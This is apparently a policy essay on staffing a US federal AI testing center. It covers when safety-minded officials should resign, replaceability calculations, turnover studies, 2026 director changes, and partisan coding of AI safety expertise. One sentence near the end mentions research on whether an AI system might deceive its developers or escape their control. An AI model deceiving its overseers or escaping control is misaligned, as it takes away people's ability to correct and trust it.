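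Borrowing staff is the quickest way to fix a shortage of trainers. NIFA did this successfully for a few months, but BLM took staff from state offices, which then fell behind. The federal AI center could ask METR or Britain's AI Security Institute for seven experienced testers for 18 months, which in the model would be just long enough to train the first group. If the seven then went home, the center would have 23 experienced testers of its own and could train the rest the following year. METR would find it very hard to lend so many, but the larger British institute might manage it if the two governments agreed in advance.

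## Who fills the seat when a safety-minded official resigns

The model of rebuilding included testers who stay or come back, but not the people the center might hire in the meantime. A later government loses little if a good successor takes over a tester's post within weeks, but much more if the post stays empty until 2029 or goes to someone who does the work badly. The loss therefore depends on the official's replaceability, which is how much of their work would still get done, and how well, if they left.

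### The replaceability argument

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, describes a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired its next choice, who might have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. MacAskill, a philosopher then at Oxford, used this to argue that many graduates would do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving away much of the salary, because whoever took that job in their place would probably donate little.

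The argument can also favor working for an organization that does harm. MacAskill cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler also deliberately made the factories less efficient than another manager would have. A tester who thinks the government is misusing test results might similarly stay because a successor would be more willing to go along with it. But Schindler is a poor model for a civil servant in a democracy, and a tester who secretly slowed the work would ruin the trust that makes test results useful.

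The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to this way of thinking with the case of George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. If George refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments. MacAskill accepts this for George but thinks many people have no such commitment against the job they are considering, or are mistaken to hold one. An official who resigned rather than lend their name to suppressing a finding could reasonably feel as George did, even if resigning changed nothing.

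80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) partly retreated from the replaceability argument, which the organization had promoted early on. Employers sometimes find nobody suitable at the salary they offer, and their first choice may be much better than their second. Even if half of someone's apparent impact would have happened anyway, the other half can still be large. 80,000 Hours apologized for sometimes suggesting that a person's direct impact was close to zero, which may have discouraged people from taking valuable jobs.

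A successor also leaves a gap for someone else to fill. Todd (2012) called this the "Iteration Effect" in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* If a federal tester moves to METR and the center hires a METR employee to replace them, the two have only swapped places. If the center instead hires a software engineer from another field and trains them, there is one more AI tester than before.

### A simple calculation

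The expected loss from a resignation is the official's value inside government minus the successor's value times the chance that the post is filled. Suppose the official is worth 1, the successor would be worth 0.7, and the chance of filling the post is 40 percent. The loss is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7), or 0.72. If the post is certain to be filled by someone worth 0.9, the loss is 0.1.

| Situation | Chance of filling the post | Successor's value | Loss |
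|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, strong successor | 100% | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Slow hiring | 40% | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Hiring freeze | 0% | – | 1.00 |
| Slow hiring, harmful successor | 40% | −0.5 | 1.20 |
| Certain, harmful successor | 100% | −0.5 | 1.50 |

Because a hiring freeze leaves the post empty, it makes a resignation more damaging if the likely successor would have been competent, and less damaging if the successor would have done harm. Even a well-meaning tester who too readily took low scores as a sign of safety could be worse than nobody, because officials would rely on the reassurance. If the post were empty, they would at least know that nobody had checked.

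The same calculation applies to the official's new job. Suppose the official's work at METR would be worth 0.8, and METR would otherwise have had a 25 percent chance of filling the post with someone whose work would be worth 0.6. The official then adds 0.8 − (0.25 × 0.6), or 0.65. That is slightly less than the 0.72 the government loses when hiring is slow, and much more than the 0.1 it loses when a strong successor takes over. If the successor's work would be worth 0.7, leaving is the better choice when the chance of filling the federal post is above 50 percent.

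An official who leaves for a popular outside job adds much less. If the official's work in a policy post is also worth 0.8, but the post would certainly have gone to someone whose work is worth 0.7, the official adds only 0.1. The Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 AI safety fellowships, whereas METR could not fill its posts, so a skilled tester will usually add more by testing than by competing for policy jobs.

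The official's value inside government can also change. If superiors ignore the official's test results, that value might fall from 1 to 0.4, and the government would then lose little if the official left, even if the post stayed empty. But for restoration, the official's value in January 2029 matters more than their value today, and a sidelined tester who stays in practice could be worth a lot by then.

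The timing of a resignation also affects how useful the successor will be. By the next inauguration, a newcomer who started in early 2027 and learned from experienced colleagues could be nearly as good as the person they replaced, while one who started in late 2028 would have had too little time to learn. The two-year limit on reinstating clearances favors leaving later, so an official who wants to protect both the team and their own clearance has to compromise on when to leave.

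The calculation is also misleading when several people leave at once. Each of five testers might correctly expect a successor worth 0.9 if the other four stayed to train that person. If all five resign, the successors will have far fewer people to learn from, and the center will lose much more than five times 0.1.

### How likely the center is to fill a tester's post

80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what it would do if it could not hire you. A tester could ask the center's managers whether they would advertise the post again, how many qualified people applied last time and how long the last hire took.

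Whether a departing tester is replaced depends partly on whether the center is short of money or candidates. If it has good applicants but cannot pay them, the resignation frees a salary for one of them. If it already has posts it cannot fill, the resignation adds another vacancy, and the tester effectively has no replacement, because the next good applicant would have joined anyway.

The center may now be short of both money and candidates. Its $10 million allocation is so small that managers might have to leave some posts empty, even without a formal hiring freeze. If Congress grants the $27 million the administration requested, a shortage of candidates will probably limit hiring more than money does, and each experienced tester who stays will be harder to replace.

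CISA's slow return to hiring suggests that an official who resigns may not be replaced quickly. An official deciding today whether to resign would be wise to assume that their post could stay empty for at least a year.

### Who leaves after an election

Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, studied the personnel records of about 3.5 million civilian employees from 1988 to 2011. They examined whether employees left more often in the first year of a new administration than in other years, and whether they left more often from agencies whose missions clashed with the president's ideology than from other agencies. They accounted for age, occupation, education and local unemployment.

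Elections had a moderate effect on departures from the Senior Executive Service, the roughly 7,000 top career managers. About 7.7 percent left in an ordinary year and 9.3 percent in the first year of an administration, a difference of about 110 people. Over three years, the estimated departure rate was 19.75 percent under the calmest political conditions. It rose to 25.85 percent when the presidency changed hands and the agency was a low priority and ideologically at odds with the president.

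By contrast, staff in grades 13 to 15, the top of the ordinary federal scale, were 0.4 percentage points less likely to leave in a president's first year, compared with an average departure rate of 4.4 percent. The drop was largest at grade 15, just below the senior executives. Bolton and colleagues suggest that some stayed because departures above them gave them a chance of promotion.

IFP based its staffing estimates on the top of this scale, so AI testers probably resemble this group more than they resemble the senior executives. This suggests that a change of president alone would not necessarily empty a technical team. But the study excluded defense departments and people in classified or sensitive roles, and its data end long before AI companies began competing for government testers. It also counted departures without examining who filled the vacant posts, so it cannot be used to estimate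 the successor's value in the calculation.

The timing of departures may still matter to the center. Among senior executives, ideological conflict had its largest effect in an administration's third year, when it raised the chance of leaving by 1.7 percentage points. The effect largely disappeared after that. The third year of Trump's second term begins in January 2027. Employees were also less likely to leave agencies whose work the president emphasized in the State of the Union address, so the administration's new interest in AI testing might help the center keep people.

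### What a protest resignation costs the next president

Bolton and colleagues describe who leaves, but not what happens to the work afterward. Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020) model that question mathematically in *Quitting in Protest*. A president and an official each try to develop a policy, and the president chooses which one to adopt. The official then either helps carry it out or resigns with "clean hands". An election follows, and the process repeats.

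In the model, an official resigns if the distress of carrying out current policy outweighs the expected value of staying for the next president. Suppose the distress is 3 units and working for a friendly successor would be worth 8. With a 50 percent chance of such a successor, staying has an expected value of 4, so the official stays, but at 30 percent the value falls to 2.4 and the official resigns.

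Resigning does not stop the policy. The president replaces the official with a "slacker", someone who cares about the salary but not the policy, and loses almost nothing because the policy is already written. The resignation hurts the next president, especially one from the other party, who inherits an agency where nobody is motivated to develop new policies. A hostile president therefore has little reason to keep people who will mainly be useful to a successor. Cameron and de Figueiredo add that paying such people enough to stay would require one party's president to spend money for the other party's benefit.

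This resembles the problem of restoring AI testing, but the unhelpful successor is an assumption in the model. The model gives all committed officials in the agency identical views, so if one wants to leave, they all do. Real AI testers disagree about politics and the dangers of AI, so the center could find a committed successor who objects less to the administration's policies. The model also predicts that moderates will leave while people with more extreme views wait for a better president, which would be awkward for a center that needs both parties to trust it.

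The model also makes leaving look worse than it is by assuming that officials who resign never return and have no further influence on policy. *Quitting in Protest, but to Where?*, a study presented in April 2026, used LinkedIn data on federal employees who left during presidential transitions and found that those motivated by policy went disproportionately to nonprofits, where they continued to influence policy. If outside influence were worth 2 units in the example above, the official with a 50 percent chance of a friendly president would leave, because staying would be worth only 1 unit (4 − 3).

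The LinkedIn finding concerns influence, though, and a nonprofit can give its staff plenty of influence without keeping their testing skills current. It also offers little evidence of how many would return to government.

### Whether those who stay keep learning

The calculation assigns a value of 1 to an official who stays, but working under politically hostile superiors can reduce that value. Richardson, a political scientist, surveyed federal executives and found that those who differed with their political appointees on policy were more likely to consider their agency politicized. Those who considered it politicized were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build policy expertise.

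A survey like this cannot easily show which came first, because executives who had already lost interest in their work might be quicker to blame politics. It also covered executives' policy expertise, and a tester who doesn't care about policy may enjoy studying a new model whoever is president. But the explanation is plausible. Moynihan points out in *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity* that employees have little reason to improve their skills if their superiors do not value expertise and can easily remove them. Successors would face the same weak incentives, so a center that filled every post could still grow less capable.

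In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, then compared the same procurement officers under presidents of their own party and of the other. Officers who were politically at odds with the president had larger cost overruns on their contracts, by about 8 percent of the average overrun. Because the study compared each officer with themselves, the difference is unlikely to mean only that one party's supporters were worse at the job.

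That is a small loss compared with an empty post. But procurement officers mostly buy goods and services that have little to do with party politics, while AI testers work on the subject of the dispute. A morale problem could affect the testers more, and it would be harder to detect than a cost overrun.

Spenkuch and colleagues found large partisan cycles in turnover among political appointees but none in the civil service. This is compatible with the modest rise in turnover that Bolton and colleagues found among 7,000 senior executives, which would hardly change the average for a workforce of millions. Both studies found broad stability among career staff. According to Spenkuch and colleagues, a sizable share of officials are politically at odds with their leaders at any given time, so a tester who worked for a president they opposed would be in the same position as many other civil servants.

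### The director's post since April 2026

The director's post has changed hands for reasons mostly unrelated to the supply of testers. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, because of his past work for Anthropic. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reports that the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

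Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. He then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a research nonprofit, MeriTalk reports. The government quickly found a qualified successor with different strengths. Burns had worked on AI models, while Fall knew how to manage government science. Rating a successor's value with a single number would miss this difference. A center that needed money and a place in White House meetings might have gained more from Fall's experience than from Burns's.

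Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates for the job. If so, Burns was the center's last director who was expected to stay. But the official gave this explanation only after Fall had left, and it was convenient for the department.

Raman, formerly Purdue University's dean of engineering, became acting director while continuing to run NIST, an agency with thousands of employees. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. Almost 16 weeks later, on 8 November, ABC News reported that there was still none.

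Long vacancies may hurt an agency's performance. Piper and Lewis (2023), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, used a 2020 survey of federal executives to study vacancies in posts that need Senate confirmation. Executives at agencies with vacancies of three to four years rated their own agency's performance about one standard deviation lower than executives at agencies with confirmed leaders did. If performance follows a bell curve, that is like falling from the middle of the ranking to about the bottom sixth. One reason was that agencies without confirmed leaders did less long-term planning.

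People without a permanent boss might be gloomier about their own agency. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2026) addressed this by using ratings from executives who worked closely with an agency, and again found that vacancies were associated with lower performance. But presidents may leave posts empty at agencies they already neglect, so the vacancy may be partly a symptom of that neglect.

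The center's director does not need Senate confirmation, and the vacancy had lasted only months. NIST itself is the closer parallel. It went about 18 months without a confirmed director before Raman was sworn in on 30 June 2026, and the center completed many of its evaluations in that period. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government notes that acting officials generally hurt performance but sometimes bring needed expertise. Raman knows engineering and now has a direct interest in NIST's future, but he can give the center only part of his time.

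### Why testers are harder to replace than directors

The center's technical work continued through these changes. It published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three days before Fall resigned and its assessment of Kimi K3 three days after. During the June dispute over Anthropic's models, Anthropic said that the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong, but a US official said that the center had at first found the company's changes inadequate. In both accounts, the center's own staff made the technical judgment.

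A director's resignation need not interrupt testing, at least for a few months. It is more likely to hurt hiring and budget negotiations, and to delay decisions that a temporary leader is reluctant to make. A permanent director might also have been better able to negotiate over the plan to move three senior officials to the White House.

Directors considering resignation can't be sure how good their successor would be. The administration can nearly always name someone, at least temporarily, but it may choose them for loyalty or for having no connection with a distrusted company. Staying may not help for long if the director is unwelcome, since the White House can remove them anyway.

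When a tester resigns, the main uncertainty is whether anyone will fill the post. The White House has less reason to pick testers individually, and a good engineer could probably do useful work after some training. But the center has to recruit that engineer at a much lower salary than companies offer and complete the hiring process. A tester with civil service protection can also stay in the post, so a vacancy is more often the tester's own choice.

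Testers who decide to leave can reduce the loss by planning their departure. Suppose one gives six months' notice and helps recruit and train a successor. If this raises the chance of filling the post from 40 to 80 percent and the successor's value from 0.7 to 0.9 of the departing tester's, the expected loss falls from 0.72 to 0.28 of that tester's value. At IFP's estimated cost per employee, paying both people would cost the center about $29,000 for each month they overlapped.

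## How AI safety expertise becomes identified with one party

A well-qualified successor does not help the center if the White House objects to the person's former employer. This seems to have happened to Collin Burns in April 2026. His removal is the clearest case so far in AI testing of partisan coding, the process by which people come to see a subject or a group of experts as belonging to one political party.

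People who worry that AI safety expertise will become identified with one party usually describe it happening in steps. First, officials from one administration take jobs at companies or groups close to its party. The other party then concludes that their whole field is a party project and, once in power, turns away qualified candidates because of the association. If they are right, someone who leaves government to preserve expertise could make it harder for others to bring it back. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

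### Collin Burns's four days

The Commerce Department's version came out first. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported on 23 April that the department had picked Burns, then chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but didn't say why.

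The Washington Post reported that Burns had to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Burns had been in the job for four days and that many people blamed his departure on the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Khanna asked Lutnick for the specific justification for the departure.

The two versions differ on whether Burns had started work, though people often start a job before they finish the paperwork. The department gave no reason, so the versions do not conflict on that point. The Anthropic connection is therefore the best explanation available, though the department did not confirm it.

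The objection to that connection was probably to Anthropic in particular, rather than to a conflict of interest. A director who had just left Anthropic would have had to judge its models and those of its competitors, which would worry any administration, but the usual remedy is recusal. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and nobody reports that as a problem. When Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September, the government apparently let him stay on as an adviser.

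Burns's case does not fit the usual sequence well. There is no mention in these reports of him working for the Biden administration or a Democratic group, and he was joining the government rather than leaving it. The Commerce Department chose him during the government's fight with Anthropic, so at least one department was willing to overlook his former employer.

### Anthropic's former Biden officials

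Elizabeth Kelly joined Anthropic in March 2025, the month after she announced she was leaving the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic also hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, and took on Biden's AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, in an advisory role. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that officials at a White House meeting complained about these hires and the company's lobbying. According to The Information, Anthropic nearly hired a Republican for its top government relations job that June, then promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

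Critics used the hires against the whole company. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*, an unnamed former Trump official called Anthropic "a safe haven for Biden officials". On 1 March 2026 David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, wrote on X that Biden's AI staff had gone to work there as soon as the administration ended. The post had nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign that repeated the accusation. Trump's opponents also helped spread the label. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* presented the same hires as good news and said the Democrats now had "their own AI company".

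The label left out a lot. Fox News lists several Republicans at Anthropic, including Mary Croghan, who served in the first Trump administration, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump official on the company's board. Albergotti counted Benjamin Merkel, a legislative analyst at Anthropic, among staff who had worked for Republicans, while the Daily Beast described him as a former Biden aide. Of the former Biden officials named in these articles, only Kelly had worked at the testing institute.

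The $174 million in the Examiner's headline covers donations by Anthropic's board members, investors and chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei gave about $214,000 of it, or roughly 0.1 percent, while Dustin Moskovitz gave $38 million to a group supporting Kamala Harris. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave $200,000 to Biden's 2024 campaign and once compared Trump to Hitler, but he later praised Trump, and the Daily Beast counted him on the Republican side.

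### Policy disputes as an explanation

Hostility to the institute began before its former staff could have caused it. Before Kelly joined Anthropic, Trump had rescinded Biden's AI order and Vice President JD Vance had mocked worries about safety. The institute was already easy to associate with Biden. In February 2025, Lawfare described it as having led much of his administration's research and development on AI policy.

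The administration's main clashes with Anthropic also began with disagreements about policy or the company's conduct:

| When | What they disagreed about | What officials or Trump objected to |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Overriding state AI laws; a deal to send AI chips to Gulf states | Anthropic's lobbying and its Biden hires |
| October 2025 | State AI laws; how dangerous AI is | "Fear-mongering" and acting as a "foe" |
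| February–March 2026 | Limits on military use of Anthropic's models | A "woke" company; Biden hires |
| June 2026 | Safeguards on Mythos and Fable | A dismissive attitude and "ideological differences" |

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Sacks's post about Biden's staff came two days later. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge has since concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

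Hiring Republicans did not end the administration's backlash against Anthropic, which suggests that hiring was not the main problem. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Amodei publicly listed former Trump officials the company had hired, its government contracts, and its support for the AI Action Plan. The Pentagon still cut the company off four months later.

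The government's need for an Anthropic model did much more to improve relations. Axios reported that by 29 April, days after Burns's removal, the White House was drafting a way for agencies to get around the designation. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) explained that officials had found the company's most advanced models too powerful to ignore. Neither article mentions any change in Anthropic's staff. The improvement came too late to help Burns and did not extend to Hegseth, who was still calling the company's leader an "ideological lunatic".

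Republican credentials do not prevent such attacks either. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, had advised the Trump White House before he joined OpenAI. When he criticized how agencies were discouraging the use of Chinese AI, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called him the industry's "supreme village idiot", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). But Michael attacked Ball's intelligence, not his party. When the experts are former Biden officials, a critic can easily turn a disagreement about one policy into a case against the whole group.

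Policy and personnel are hard to separate completely, because companies tend to hire people who agree with them. Buchanan helped design Biden's limits on chip exports, and he opposed the Gulf deal while he was advising Anthropic. Still, policy disputes explain the administration's fight with the company better than personnel does. Burns is not reported to have had any part in those disputes, though, and seems to have lost the job purely by association.

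### Support for testing among voters

Polls do not show that ordinary voters see AI testing as a Democratic cause:

| Poll | What respondents favored | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, August 2025 | A government test before AI can make important decisions about people | 81% | 84% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Government testing of advanced models for security risks | 56% | 65% |
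| AIPI, June 2026 | Required, not voluntary, review before release | 70% | 62% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety over innovation | 80% | 73% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | More regulation of AI | 74% | 61% |

The first poll, Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is the most careful, because respondents read arguments for and against each proposal before they answered. Its questions covered AI used in areas such as hiring and health care, but not whether a model could help build a weapon.

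AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked about the kind of testing the center does. AIPI is an advocacy group, but its question included the case against testing. Each party's group had only about 350 people, so the Republicans' nine-point lead could be due to chance. The same respondents split far more sharply on a truly partisan question, with 81 percent of the Republicans and 5 percent of the Democrats approving of Trump's performance.

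Pollsters with opposite leanings found similar overall support for regulation. Support was 66 percent in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive group Navigator Research, and 64 percent in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from Rasmussen Reports, a firm popular with conservatives. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) surveyed Republican voters in May 2026. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that 71 percent preferred mandatory testing and 17 percent voluntary testing. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), 81 percent said the government should be able to delay a model that national security experts considered a serious threat.

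The parties differ more about who should be trusted with AI. *Trump and AI* (2026) found that 40 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats approved of Trump's AI policy. Rasmussen found that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue, which gives their candidates a reason to campaign on it and could make Republicans warier of it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of other countries, including China.

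These results are encouraging for a president who wants to rebuild the center, but they would not have saved Burns, because a few officials decide who runs the center and most voters have probably never heard of it.

### Republican allies in Washington

Some Republican politicians also support the center. Senator Budd (2026), who asked the White House to let the center publish, called its experts a trusted resource for America's top AI companies. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write the center into law passed its committee unanimously. The administration turned to the center for help after Mythos appeared.

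Budd argued from American leadership and competition with China and did not appeal to AI safety as a cause. The center's work on cyberattacks and Chinese models fits that argument well. Research on whether an AI system might deceive its developers or escape their control is harder to present that way, so it may be more likely to become identified with one party, even though it requires many of the same skills.

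### How trust in other experts split by party

Attitudes can change, as they have toward science more generally. In a 2012 study of American survey data, the sociologist Gordon Gauchat found that conservatives trusted science more than liberals or moderates did in 1974, but less than either group by 2010. His data could not show how much scientists' own behavior contributed to the change.

An experiment by Floyd Jiuyun Zhang, published in 2023, tested one possible cause by showing some participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who saw this trusted the journal much less and were less likely to seek its information about COVID-19. Biden supporters' trust in the journal hardly rose.

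An endorsement by a famous journal is much more noticeable than an official's change of job. Still, the result suggests that former testers should be careful about campaigning as a group, such as signing a joint letter for a candidate. A public letter about a specific test result would carry less risk, because readers could judge it on the evidence.

### Political donations

People who work on AI safety and might want a government post are often advised to consider their job prospects before donating to a politician. An administration has to screen many job candidates quickly, and a donation to the other side is an easy reason to reject someone. Federal campaign reports name anyone who gives a politician's campaign more than $200 in an election cycle, so recruiters can find even modest donations.

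The usual advice is that someone who would work only for one party can safely give to that party. Someone who is seriously considering a policy career and would work for a Republican administration should avoid giving to Democrats, and probably should not donate at all unless they would otherwise give a large sum. Gifts to a presidential candidate tend to harm career prospects more than other gifts, and a spouse's donations can matter for the most closely examined posts. Small donations are especially hard to justify, since $300 does little for a campaign but stays on the record as long as $3,000.

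There is a good argument against applying this advice to everyone. If nobody who understood AI donated, politicians who took its risks seriously would face well-funded opponents without that money. Only a few people need to avoid donating. By one rough estimate, the government is unlikely to need more than about 40 technical experts while it is also selective about their politics.

The concern applies mainly to political appointees. Federal law forbids agencies to consider party affiliation when they fill career posts, which include most of the center's testing jobs. A tester who gave $500 to a Democrat in 2024 could still apply for a career post, but might do worse as a candidate for director. Nobody seems to have measured how often people lose or are denied jobs because of donations, and none of the reports about Burns mentions any donations.

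### Whether staying avoids the label

Career officials cannot count on being seen as neutral. Critics treated 18F's staff as partisan, although many had served presidents of both parties. Vinh Nguyen, a data scientist at the National Security Agency, lost his clearance while still working there. Some AI testers were vulnerable simply because a Democratic administration had hired them.

The testers have nevertheless fared much better than 18F. Most of them apparently kept their jobs, and the government later relied on them to judge Anthropic's repairs. They were also less publicly visible than 18F's staff. A tester hired under Biden who stays on under Trump has a record of serving administrations of both parties, which is the best answer to an accusation of partisanship.

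That record could look different to Democrats. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in a February 2026 survey that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. By Pew's figures, 36 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans trusted the country to regulate AI well, according to The Washington Times (2026). If a Democratic president came to believe that testers had helped the administration punish Anthropic, some testers could lose influence. Written records of what they found and who overruled them would be a useful defense.

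People who leave can avoid much of the partisan label by choosing their next employer carefully. Laurie Locascio left as NIST's director to run the American National Standards Institute (Fortune, 2025), and her move does not seem to have drawn the complaints that Kelly's did. National laboratories and universities are similarly safe, though some have political ties of their own, such as the links between Georgetown's AI policy center and the Biden White House. METR has no formal tie to either party, but critics have attacked its links to effective altruism, and the former Trump official quoted by the Examiner criticized Anthropic for the same links.

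### The effect on rebuilding the center

Ties to a party help most if that party wins. Albergotti suggested in 2025 that Anthropic might be better placed under the next president, and the same could be true of former officials who work there. A Democratic president's transition team would know and trust many of them and could appoint them quickly.

The same ties would hinder rebuilding under a Republican who wanted to restore the center but would not hire people linked to Democrats. In the simple model of rebuilding, a center with three remaining testers would need 42 months to reach full strength if all seven who left had become associated with Democrats. The wait would be a year shorter if four of them had spent the intervening years at organizations without that association and came back promptly. Rebuilding therefore depends more on whether nearly all the testers join companies like Anthropic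 than on whether any one of them does.

Even a Democratic president could make the center more vulnerable later by staffing it quickly in 2029. If the president filled its senior posts with people from Anthropic and Democratic think tanks, a Republican successor in 2033 would have an obvious reason to remove them. The testers below them might then leave too, or lose access to decision-makers. The president could reduce this risk by keeping the testers who had worked under Trump, including those hired in 2026, and by choosing a director whom Republicans such as Budd and Obernolte would defend. That might take a few months longer than appointing a familiar candidate, but an acting director could keep tests running in the meantime, as Arvind Raman did after Fall resigned.
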